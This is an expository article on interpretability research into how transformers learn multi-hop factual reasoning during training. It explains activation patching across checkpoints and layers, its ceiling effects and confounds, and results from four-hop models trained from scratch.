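# How circuits for multi-hop reasoning form during training: causal effects by checkpoint and layer

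## Multi-hop questions, circuits and training checkpoints

A multi-hop question requires applying several facts in order. For example, answering "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" requires knowing who instructs Jennifer and who teaches that person. A language model may write down the intermediate name before answering, or it may answer directly, in which case any lookup has to happen inside the network. To find out how a network learns to do this, researchers save copies of it during training and test which internal parts of each copy affect the answer.

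### One question, written out

The Jennifer question comes from Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, who trained small language models on invented facts about people. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Jennifer, instructor, Robert), and treat each relation as a function that takes one entity to another. A single stored triple is an atomic fact. If Robert's teacher is Adam, the whole question becomes

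$$r_2(r_1(e)) = \text{teacher}(\text{instructor}(\text{Jennifer})) = \text{teacher}(\text{Robert}) = \text{Adam}$$

Here $e$ is the subject, Jennifer; $r_1$ is "instructor" and $r_2$ is "teacher". Each lookup is called a hop. Robert is the bridge entity, because the first hop produces his name and the second hop uses it. The question never mentions him. A k-hop question has the form $r_k(\dots r_1(e))$ and passes through k − 1 bridge entities.

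The English sentence gives the relations in the reverse of the order in which they apply, so "teacher", which applies last, comes first and "Jennifer" comes at the end. Other experiments give the model three symbols instead of English, in the order $e, r_1, r_2$. The order affects where in the input a model can start working out the answer.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested large models trained on ordinary text with the same kind of question. They used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six models, they collected between about 200 and 600 cases in which the model got both single facts right but the combined question wrong.

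A model can answer correctly without multi-hop reasoning. It might produce "Yoko Ono" merely because her name often appears near the song's title. Biran and colleagues therefore excluded every question that a model could still answer after they deleted either the song or the word "performer". *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once direct shortcuts were removed. Such shortcuts are a large part of the reason researchers train small models from scratch on invented facts, since they then know exactly what the models have seen.

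### Why information only moves up

The models in these experiments are decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. With $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling, one layer computes

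$$m_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = m_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}(m_i^{\ell})$$

Both parts add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes as a shared communication channel. Because the outputs are added together, layer 2's output can still affect layer 9 directly. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A forward pass is one run from the input to these probabilities.

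The attention term stops at position $i$ because a causal mask blocks all later tokens. In the symbolic format $e, r_1, r_2$, the vector at $r_1$ therefore cannot depend on $r_2$. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that the model has the same state at $r_1$ whether the input is a single-fact question or the start of a two-hop one. In the English version, no position before "Jennifer" can hold anything about Robert, because the person whose instructor is needed has not yet been named, so the lookups can only happen at the last few tokens.

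A similar restriction between layers shapes two-hop reasoning. In the formula, layer $\ell$ takes its input only from layer $\ell - 1$. Suppose Robert's name first appears in the residual stream at layer 5. Layers 6 and above can use it. Layer 3 cannot, even at a later position, because its attention reads the output of layer 2, which does not contain the name. The model can send the name back to earlier layers only by outputting a token, which then enters the first layer as new input. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, calculate that a token can carry at most about 17 bits when the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. A model that must answer immediately cannot use even this route, because the first token it outputs is already the answer. Designers accept the restriction because, as *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026)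 explains, it allows training to process all positions of a text in parallel.

So the second hop has to happen in a higher layer than the first. A model may store "Robert's teacher is Adam" in its lower layers and use it to answer "Who is the teacher of Robert?" But if Robert is not represented until layer 5 in the Jennifer question, that copy can't be used, and the upper layers need the fact as well. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, concluded that their small transformers kept separate copies of facts in lower and upper layers, which affects how much each way of answering must store.

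Biran and colleagues found the same order in large models. For questions that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, they could read the bridge entity at the end of the first-hop phrase in about half of cases. In those cases, it first appeared at layer 7.7 on average. The final answer became readable at the end of the prompt around layer 17. For questions the models got wrong, they copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and reran the layers in between, which gave the model extra depth. This corrected up to 66% of the failures. The figure is an upper bound on what back-copying could achieve, because it counts a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked. It still suggests that many of these models had the second fact but reached the bridge entity too late to use it.

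### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

A circuit is the set of internal states and connections that carries out a particular computation in a model. More formally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, whose nodes are components or represented features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuit that researchers find depends on how they draw the graph, what they intervene on and how they score the result.

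Circuits in work on multi-hop questions usually have coarse nodes. Wang and colleagues drew their circuit from whole residual-stream states at layers 0, 5 and 8 of an eight-layer model. Yao and colleagues use "circuit" for the layers in which changing the bridge entity alters the answer. A "first-hop circuit" in this sense is a location with an effect, which is much less detailed than a map of how the model's components connect.

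A network can answer the Jennifer question with either of two circuits. A memorizing circuit goes directly from the combination "Jennifer, instructor, teacher" to "Adam", without finding Robert. A generalizing circuit finds Robert and then his teacher, so it also works for combinations that never appeared in training. Both circuits answer the training questions correctly, so researchers have to test on held-out combinations to tell them apart.

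Sometimes a model answers held-out questions correctly only long after it has learned the training questions. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave this delay its name in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on those equations was close to perfect in under 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until 100,000 steps, and its accuracy came close to perfect only after nearly a million.

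That example is deliberately extreme. Power and colleagues switched off weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that speeds up generalization, to show how late the change can come. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves stayed much closer together. A generalizing circuit can therefore form without a long wait, and we can infer little from a long wait about what happens inside the network during it. Wang and colleagues later found grokking on two-hop questions about invented facts.

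### Four kinds of unseen question

A held-back question can be new in several ways. Take a model that has learned these four atomic facts, each as a separate training example:

- Jennifer's instructor is Robert.
- Lisa's instructor is Robert.
- Robert's teacher is Adam.
- Robert's advisor is Helen.

Suppose the facts about Jennifer's instructor and Robert's teacher also appear inside two-hop training questions. One question might ask for the mentor of Jennifer's instructor, and another for the teacher of Emil's sponsor, who is Robert. These two facts are in-distribution (ID). The facts about Lisa's instructor and Robert's advisor appear in training only on their own, so they are out-of-distribution (OOD). The OOD label can mislead, because the model has seen these facts and can usually recite them, but it has never had to combine them with other facts.

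The four two-hop questions below are not in the training data. Their names label the first fact and then the second as ID (I) or OOD (O).

| Question | First fact | Second fact | Answer | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher of the instructor of Jennifer | ID | ID | Adam | Test-II |
| Teacher of the instructor of Lisa | OOD | ID | Adam | Test-OI |
| Advisor of the instructor of Jennifer | ID | OOD | Helen | Test-IO |
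| Advisor of the instructor of Lisa | OOD | OOD | Helen | Test-OO |

Wang and colleagues introduced the division and tested the two pure cases, II and OO. Ye and colleagues added the mixed ones. Their dataset has 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 atomic facts, of which 38,000 are ID and 2,000 OOD. The training data includes all the atomic facts plus 273,600 two-hop questions made from ID facts (Train-II). Each of the four test sets has 3,000 questions.

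The mixed sets are useful because they change one hop at a time. Failure on Test-OO could come from either hop, but a model that does well on Test-OI and badly on Test-IO is failing at the second hop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in an eight-layer transformer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, as Ye and colleagues had earlier. Accuracy rose first on the training questions, then on Test-II, and later, though less, on Test-OI. It stayed near chance on Test-IO and Test-OO no matter how long training continued.

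Even "ID" is a rough label, because a fact must also have appeared in training in the role the question requires. Ye and colleagues removed every training question that used certain ID facts as the second hop, but kept the questions that used them as the first hop. The model then failed on unseen questions that needed those facts as the second hop.

Yao and colleagues instead draw their training questions at random from all possible questions, so practically every relevant fact appears in some training question. Their held-out questions correspond to Test-II, and high accuracy on them does not show that a model can combine a fact it has only seen alone with other facts.

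### What checkpoints add

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the model's parameters at one point in training. Researchers can run and examine it just as they would the finished model. Yao and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on four-hop questions for 40,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then applied activation patching at each layer of each checkpoint, replacing the model's internal state with the state from a different question and recording how far the probability of the correct answer fell. For one bridge entity, this gives a grid of training steps by layers with roughly 480 measurements.

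Such a grid can show which hop starts to affect the answer first, or whether all of them start together. It shows the layers where each hop affects the answer and whether those layers change later in training. It also shows whether an effect grows over many checkpoints or jumps between one and the next, though if checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, a change that takes 300 steps will look instantaneous. Comparing the grid with the accuracy curve shows whether the internal change comes before, after or at the same time as the model starts answering unseen questions correctly.

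Accuracy alone is not enough to determine how a multi-hop circuit forms during training. A chain of lookups fails if any hop is missing, so a model that has learned three of four hops may score no better than a model that has learned none.

It is also hard to infer from a finished model how its circuit formed, because different training histories can produce similar circuits. In the finished models of both Yao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, lower layers handle the earlier hop and higher layers the later one. Their checkpoints show two different histories, neither of them a simple progression from lower to higher layers. In the four-hop model of Yao and colleagues, the effects of the different bridge entities appeared at about the same point in training. In the two-hop model of Wang and colleagues, the bridge entity was already readable in the middle layers when grokking began, and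 the second hop formed gradually in the upper layers over a long stretch of further training.

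## How to measure causal effects at every layer and checkpoint

Yao and colleagues make each activation patching measurement with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a question, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the correct answer, $P_{\text{clean}}$.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a different question, and the researchers save its residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the answer.
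3. In the patched run, the model reads the clean question again, but the researchers overwrite the residual stream at that layer and position with the saved vector. The layers above carry on from there. $P_{\text{patched}}$ is the probability that the model now gives to the clean question's answer.

The causal effect is the fall in probability, $P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patched}}$. The average effect over $N$ questions, for hop $i$, layer $\ell$ and checkpoint $t$, is

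$$\bar{E}_i(\ell, t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q=1}^{N} \left[ P_{\text{clean}}(q, t) - P_{\text{patched}}(q, i, \ell, t) \right]$$

An effect of 0.9 means the replacement removed nearly all of the model's support for the right answer, while an effect near 0 means it barely changed that support. Measuring every layer at every checkpoint gives one checkpoint-by-layer map for each hop.

The maps take 4.32 million patched runs (40 checkpoints × 12 layers × 3 hops × 3,000 questions). They also take 120,000 clean runs, and only 360,000 corrupted runs because each corrupted run supplies the states for all 12 layers.

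Patching every token position as well would take many times more compute. Yao and colleagues justify patching only the last position with a separate test on their finished four-hop model. Patching had no noticeable effect at any position between the person's name and the last token. Patching the relation words did have an effect, even at fairly high layers, but when the researchers replaced only the MLP outputs, the effect appeared only in the first layer. They conclude that information about a relation stays at that relation's position until the model moves it to the last position. An early checkpoint could still do some of the computation at other positions, which patching only the last position would miss.

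### A three-hop example

The choice of corrupted question determines what a patch tests. To isolate one hop, Yao and colleagues choose a corrupted question in which that hop's entity is different and all the other hops' entities are the same. Here is an invented pair for the first hop:

- **Clean:** Who is the mentor of the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer? (Jennifer → Robert → Adam → Emma)
- **Corrupted:** Who is the mentor of the supervisor of the instructor of Gavin? (Gavin → Flora → Adam → Emma)

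The first bridge entity changes from Robert to Flora. The second bridge entity is still Adam, and the answer is still Emma. Suppose also that Flora's teacher is Liam, and that Liam's mentor is Edwin. If the model has found the first bridge by layer 2, the second by layer 4 and the answer by layer 6, patching gives something like this:

| Layer patched | Clean state | Replacement | What the layers above compute | $P_{\text{clean}}$ | $P_{\text{patched}}$ | Effect |
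|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Robert | Flora | Flora's teacher is Liam, whose mentor is Edwin | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 4–5 | Adam | Adam | Adam's mentor is Emma | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 6 and above | Emma | Emma | Emma | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The patch changes only the last position, so the relation words still come from the Jennifer question. When patched at layer 2, the model therefore applies "teacher" to Flora and reaches Edwin. By layer 4 it has found Adam in both questions, so the patch makes no difference. Information about Robert may remain in the residual stream, since layers add to it rather than clear it, but later layers no longer use that information.

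For the second hop, the corrupted question could ask for the patron of the advisor of Jennifer's instructor, where Robert's advisor is Helen and Helen's patron is Emma. Robert and Emma stay the same and only Adam is replaced, by Helen, so the effect appears at layers 4 and 5. Repeating this for each bridge entity gives a separate band of layers for each one. An ordinary corrupted question with a different answer would show where the effect starts but not where it ends, because patching the top layers would insert the wrong answer.

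The pair works only if the relation for the second hop differs between the two questions. If the corrupted question had also asked for a teacher, and Flora's teacher were Adam, the patched run would have gone from Flora to Adam to Emma, and the effect would have been zero even though the model was using the first bridge entity. With random pairing among 20 relations, this would happen in about one pair in 20 and slightly lower the average effect.

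The lower edge of a band is also ambiguous. Jennifer's name might reach the last position before the model looks up her instructor. Replacing "Jennifer" with "Gavin" at that point would also lead to Flora, Liam and Edwin. So the effect starts at the layer where the state begins to determine the first bridge entity, which may be below the layer where the model retrieves that entity.

### The ceiling on held-out questions

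A probability cannot be negative, so $P_{\text{patched}} \geq 0$ and no effect can be larger than $P_{\text{clean}}$. The same holds for the averages:

$$\bar{E}_i(\ell, t) \leq \bar{P}_{\text{clean}}(t) \quad \text{for every hop } i \text{ and layer } \ell$$

At some checkpoint, the model might give the correct answers to held-out questions an average probability of 0.02, only slightly above the 0.01 expected from choosing at random among the 100 possible answers in the larger dataset of Yao and colleagues. No cell in any map could then exceed 0.02, so every hop would look absent on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

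Suppose the model learns the first lookup by step 8,000, the second by step 11,000 and the third by step 15,000, when accuracy jumps. The ceiling stays near zero until step 15,000 and then rises for all the hops at once, so the maps would look much the same if the model had learned all three lookups at step 15,000. This matters for Yao and colleagues' finding that three hops appeared together at around step 17,000, because they measured probability on held-out questions.

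Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran into the reverse of this problem. They looked for attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) that lower the probability of the correct name in a sentence. They patched clean states into a corrupted run where that probability averaged only 0.03. No head could lower the average by more than 0.03, and they missed one of the two heads known to have this effect. With a stronger corruption, the probability was 0.0005 and they missed both. They still found both heads when they used a measure based on logits.

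Whatever the scale, causal effects can also miss a hop that the model has already learned. If the model finds Robert but cannot yet look up Robert's teacher, Robert has no causal effect on the answer. A blank map therefore means only that the hop does not yet affect the answer.

### Ways around the ceiling

Dividing the average effect by the average $P_{\text{clean}}$ sets the maximum to 1 at every checkpoint. If a patch lowers the probability from 0.02 to 0.005, the relative effect is 0.75. But when the model is close to guessing, much of that 0.02 may be unrelated to the chain of facts, and a patch that just makes Emma a less likely guess will look like a strong first-hop effect. Dividing one average by the other is safer than averaging the ratios for individual questions, because a question that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a relative effect of −99 and could outweigh hundreds of others.

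A component's effect can look small when the correct answer's probability is near zero, and logit differences avoid this problem. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities. If a component adds 2 to the correct answer's logit, the answer's probability might go from 0.002 to 0.015 or from 0.27 to 0.73, depending on where it started. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the difference between two logits most, because components mostly contribute to logits by addition.

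Zhang and Nanda scale the logit difference so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run. This scaling doesn't carry over to hop-specific corruption, where both questions have the same answer and the two runs may hardly differ. It is more natural to compare the logit for Emma with the logit for Edwin, the answer that the patch should produce if the model follows the chain. Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about false positives still applies, because a patch that damages the model in general will flatten its output and shrink the difference. The two logits therefore need checking separately.

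Wang and colleagues instead measured effects on 300 two-hop training questions. Their model answered its training questions almost perfectly throughout grokking, so a low starting probability couldn't hide an effect. However, the model probably answers these questions from memory early on. A weak first-hop effect at that stage shows that the model has another route to the answer, but not whether it could use the bridge entity on a new question. The approach also doesn't cover the period before the model has fitted its training questions, so it is most useful when generalization comes long after that.

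I think the best remedy for an unused first hop is to stop measuring at the answer.

Researchers can patch a lower layer and check whether a higher layer's state changes as the chain implies. Wang and colleagues' method allows this because its target can be any internal state. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest using internal quantities as measures.

### Sudden jumps and smooth improvement

An all-or-nothing score can jump while the log-probability of the right answer improves smoothly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden abilities reported in larger models came from the choice of metric. Multi-hop questions are especially prone to this because every lookup must succeed. If three independent lookups each succeed 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 2.7% of the time. The chain's success rate rises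 to 22% when each lookup succeeds 60% of the time, and to 73% when each succeeds 90% of the time.

The argument doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams and found the same tipping point in accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and a squared-error score. Probability is a non-linear function of the logits, so the logits could still change smoothly. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that sharp transitions also appear in internal representations during single training runs.

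In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of a real internal change. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The correct token's probability jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Copying attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. A similar transplant might show whether an early hop already worked and the model lacked only the later one.

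### Causal strength, probes and the logit lens

Patching measures whether a state affects the output, while other methods measure whether it contains the bridge entity. The two approaches can give different checkpoints for when the same hop forms.

| Method | Quantity | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | Fall in the correct answer's probability | The answer depends on the patched state | Cannot exceed $P_{\text{clean}}$ |
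| Causal strength | Share of top predictions that a patch alters | The state can change which token comes first | Ignores changes that leave the top token in place |
| Linear probe | Accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the state | The state contains information about the bridge entity | The model may not use that information |
| Logit lens | Rank of the bridge entity when the output layer reads the state | The state contains the entity in a form the output layer can read | Misses information in other forms |

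Wang and colleagues measure causal strength. They replace one input token with another of the same type, such as one relation with another, so that the correct answer changes. They then patch the resulting state into the normal run and count how often the top prediction changes. If the original answer's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the causal effect is 0.40, but the question counts as unchanged because that answer is still the top prediction. If the probability falls from 0.35 to 0.30 and another token overtakes it, the question counts as changed, although the causal effect is only 0.05. Causal strength can exceed $P_{\text{clean}}$ because wrong predictions can change too. On questions the model gets wrong, however, a high score may just mean that its guesses are unstable.

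Yao and colleagues trained each probe by freezing the model and fitting a linear classifier to predict the bridge entity from the model's internal states. They used 80% of their 3,000 test questions for training and 20% for evaluation, with a separate probe for each hop. Chance accuracy was 1%. A study across training needs new probes at each checkpoint, because the model may change how it represents an entity. These probes can detect a bridge entity such as Robert before the model can complete the rest of the chain, which patching at the answer can't do.

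The logit lens needs no training. Wang and colleagues apply it by passing a state through the model's final normalization and output matrix, then record the mean reciprocal rank of the bridge entity. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 10 on three questions give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. In their model, the bridge entity scored highly when grokking began, while its causal connection to the answer was still very weak. The causal measure alone would have made the first hop seem to form much later.

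Cross-query patching moves a state between questions that share a bridge entity, to test whether the model represents Robert in the same way in each. None of the methods above shows this by itself.

### Corrupted inputs and compensation

Some researchers corrupt a question by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors instead of replacing its tokens to make another question. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced peaks in the measured effect two to five times as high as replacement did, and a clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared with replacement. In a separate task, noise also disrupted the attention of heads that normally copy the correct name. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible, since the model then processes an ordinary input.

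A patched run is still artificial. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions produce states unlike any the model normally has. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. A hop-specific patch makes this less likely by inserting a complete state from a real question, but it still combines that state with the words of another question.

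In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how serious this problem is by planting hidden pathways in language models. The distance between a patched state and normal states was a poor guide to whether an intervention had succeeded through a planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. That is fairly reassuring for small transformers, although the check can miss unusual combinations of individually normal neurons. This limitation is another reason to check whether the model answers Edwin, because few kinds of disruption would produce that answer, while many would make Emma less likely.

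The effect also depends on the rest of the model. Putting a corrupted state into a clean run, as Yao and colleagues do, tests whether the clean state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. The reverse, denoising, tests whether a clean state is enough to restore the answer. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

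where the interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It tends to be small when the clean and corrupted inputs are similar.

In the Jennifer example, the interaction is unavoidable because a bridge entity matters only in combination with the relation that the model applies to it, as expected in a lookup. Noising puts Flora into the Jennifer question and lowers Emma's probability by 0.92. Denoising puts Robert into the Gavin question, whose answer was already Emma. If Robert's supervisor leads to someone else, the patch breaks a correct answer, so the denoising effect is −0.92 and the interaction is 0.92 − (−0.92) = 1.84. Because of this dependence on the relation, the first-hop effect can grow between checkpoints when the upper layers get better at using Robert, even if the layers that find him don't change.

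Other components may also compensate for a patch. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when the usual ones fail, and cite work in which these heads compensated for about 70% of the loss. Patching the whole residual stream at the last position limits this, because it replaces the contributions of all the lower layers there at once. Higher layers could still attend to the earlier tokens and repeat the lookup. If a model develops more such redundancy late in training, the measured effect may fall even as the hop becomes more reliable.

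Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time generally cannot test whether one component's effect depends on another. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the interaction they predicted was over ten times more visible when they patched both sites together. Two neat bands therefore don't prove that the second lookup uses the result of the first. A direct check for the Jennifer question would be to insert Flora at layer 2 and see whether Liam appears at layer 4.

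### Checkpoint spacing, onset and random seeds

Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart cannot show the order of two changes that happen within the same interval. Pythia's public checkpoints are closer together at the start of training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then come every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommends roughly logarithmic spacing, such as steps 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 later in training. This takes little compute, but hops that formed at steps 12,000 and 25,000 would both first appear at 30,000. One solution is to find the transition with widely spaced checkpoints, then repeat the training run with the same seed and save more often. Saving every 100 steps over a 4,000-step window gives 40 checkpoints, which would require another 4.32 million patched runs.

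Baherwani and colleagues define the onset of an ability as the first checkpoint at which the correct token is the model's top prediction, and estimate its date as the midpoint between that checkpoint and the one before. They find the checkpoint by binary search, which takes about eight checks instead of 154. Binary search works only if the model keeps the ability once it appears, which they verified for their tasks. Causal effects can shrink or move to other layers, so it is safer to measure them at every checkpoint.

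The onset of a causal effect also depends on the threshold. Suppose these are the largest effects across layers for two hops:

| Step | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 11,000 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 12,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| End of training | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The order in which the two hops appear can change with the threshold, so an ordering is only convincing if it holds at several reasonable thresholds. With a threshold of 0.12, the second hop appears first, but with 0.20, both appear at step 11,000. If the threshold is half of each hop's final effect, the second hop appears at step 11,000 and the first at step 12,000. With a threshold of 0.40, the second hop never appears.

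Sampling error is a smaller problem. The effect on one question lies between −1 and 1, so with 3,000 independently sampled questions the standard error of the average is at most about 0.018. But if the effect on each question jumps abruptly at a different time, the average rises gradually and the jumps are hidden. Baherwani and colleagues evaluated prompts individually partly because the timing varied among them.

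Random seeds, which set the model's initial parameters and often the order of its training data, can matter much more. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The same ability appeared at very different points in training, and it never appeared in some of the smaller models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs with different seeds can split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, so improvement with model size looks sudden for some seeds and smooth for others.

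Averaging causal-effect maps over seeds can mislead. If three runs each change abruptly, at steps 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000, their average rises in stages over 10,000 steps. It is better to find the order in which the hops appear within each run, then count how many runs share it. Yao and colleagues trained their four-hop model with three seeds, and all three runs reached 100% accuracy, but their checkpoint maps show only one model. We can't tell from the final accuracy whether the hops appeared in the same order in the other two.

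## Four-hop reasoning trained from scratch: hops learned together or in sequence

Yao and colleagues built their four-hop task on an invented population of 500 people, divided into five tiers of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as "instructor", "teacher" and "mentor", and each relation leads to a randomly chosen person in the tier above. For example, Jennifer in the bottom tier might have an instructor, Robert, in the second tier, whose teacher, Adam, is in the third. Four lookups starting from the bottom tier therefore always end in the top tier. Top-tier people have relations too, but these lead to 100 extra names that no question uses.

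The training data consists of 500 entity profiles, each a paragraph listing all 20 facts about one person, and questions with their answers. Every question starts from someone in the bottom tier, so Robert's facts serve only as the second hop of a question, and Adam's only as the third. But in the two-hop task of Wang, Yue and colleagues, the same fact could serve as either hop, which is why their model needed two copies.

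The model is GPT-2 small with random initial parameters. It has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Every name is a single token. Training lasted 40,000 steps for four-hop questions about this population and 20,000 steps for the other tasks.

### The price of an extra hop

With 100 starting people and 20 relations per hop, there are $100 \times 20^k$ possible k-hop questions. Yao and colleagues trained the two-hop model on 20,000 questions, half of those available. They used this number as the base budget (×1) and used multiples of it for longer questions. They counted a model as having learned the task if its accuracy on held-out questions was above 80%.

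| Hops | Possible questions | Largest budget that failed | Smallest budget that worked | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | None tested | 20,000 (×1), 99.9% accuracy | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 (×5), 4.9% accuracy | 200,000 (×10), 94.6% accuracy | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 (×50), 6.3% accuracy | 2,000,000 (×100), 100% accuracy | 12.5% |

They describe this growth as exponential, but the measurements are too coarse to confirm the exact sequence of 1, 10 and 100. Two hops might need fewer than 20,000 questions, since that was the smallest budget they tried, and going from three hops to four could multiply the requirement by anywhere from 5 to 20. Still, the requirement also grew steeply in a smaller population of 250 people and 10 relations, where the budgets that worked were 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 questions.

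Pretraining GPT-2 small did not change the ×10 and ×100 budgets it needed. In the smaller population, models with up to 770 million parameters needed the same budgets as GPT-2 small. Each of these checks used one run.

The budgets also depend on how long training lasts. The model reached 100% accuracy by step 5,000 when trained on 400,000 three-hop questions. With 200,000, it had reached only about 10% by then, but averaged 94.6% by the end of training. A model trained on a million four-hop questions might also succeed if training continued well past 40,000 steps, much as two-hop models do when they grok.

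Four-hop questions use more facts than two-hop questions and combine relations in many more ways (160,000 possible sequences, compared with 400). To find out which difference raises the required budget, Yao and colleagues restricted the relations allowed in the first two hops but not in the last two. When each of the first two hops always used the same relation, the ×1 budget was enough. The required budget rose quickly as they allowed more relations. They concluded that the increase comes mainly from the number of relation combinations.

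That conclusion is probably right, but the restricted task also allows an easier solution. If every question asks about the teacher of someone's instructor, the model can learn a single lookup from Jennifer to Adam without finding Robert. The restricted task has only 40,000 possible questions, as many as the two-hop task, so the ×1 budget again covers half of them. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model learned four separate lookups from 20,000 questions. Patching the restricted model could show whether its answers still depend on Robert.

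### Where the finished model looks up each fact

In the finished four-hop model, all the lookups seem to happen at the last token before the answer. Linear probes could identify all three bridge entities and the answer at that position, but had low accuracy at the other positions from Jennifer's name onward.

Patching at the last token then showed that the hops occur in order across the layers. The first bridge entity had its strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect higher up, the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the third bridge entity and the answer followed in higher layers. Yao and colleagues also infer that the model starts to read the fourth relation word at about layer 4. The model thus seems to use one or two layers per hop, so several of its 12 layers would not be needed for the hops.

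A model can appear to follow a long chain without doing so. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers, which apply the same few layers several times in one forward pass. After training on chains of up to 40 hops, some of these models appeared to solve 80-hop questions. Activation patching on a 60-hop question showed that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. Chains starting from different people could merge in that dataset, so the final relations were often enough to determine the answer, regardless of the starting person. Kohli and colleagues removed this shortcut by making every relation one-to-one.

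Yao and colleagues did not use one-to-one relations, but their chains are too short for this to matter much. With 100 people per tier and random links, two chains that start from different people and follow the same four relations end at the same answer about 4% of the time ($1 - 0.99^4$). A model that ignored Jennifer's name therefore could not get close to 100% accuracy. The strong effect of the first bridge entity is also evidence against this shortcut.

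### Three effects near step 17,000

In this model's checkpoint maps, the effects of all three bridge entities appeared around step 17,000, each in its own layers. Yao and colleagues concluded that models tend to build the circuits for different hops at the same time, rather than starting with the first hop and adding the others later.

A causal effect can't be larger than the correct answer's probability, which weakens this conclusion considerably. That probability must have been low on held-out questions before step 17,000. If it had been high while no bridge entity affected the answer, the model would have been answering new questions without using the chain, which it couldn't do from memorized answers. The effects could therefore have appeared together even if the model had learned to find Robert thousands of steps earlier. An order could be visible only during the brief period when accuracy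 rises, which may cover just one or two checkpoints.

The maps show no stage at which the model answered held-out four-hop questions while Robert, the result of the first hop, had no effect. This rules out the possibility that the model memorized the first two hops as a single step, going directly from "Jennifer, instructor, teacher" to Adam, and then looked up the remaining two facts. With two million training questions, the model could plausibly have memorized these combinations, since there are only 40,000 of them. If it had, the first-hop effect would have appeared later than the others, or never.

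The hops possibly form together because the model may have had to work out many of the facts from the four-hop questions themselves. At the ×100 budget, the 500 profiles are a tiny part of about two million training examples. If training drew examples evenly in batches of 512, the model had read each profile only about four times by step 17,000, or about 17 times if each of the four accumulated batches held 512 examples. A question whose answer depends on four unknown facts gives little information about any one of them until the model knows the others. Repeating the profiles more often, with the same set of questions, would test this explanation.

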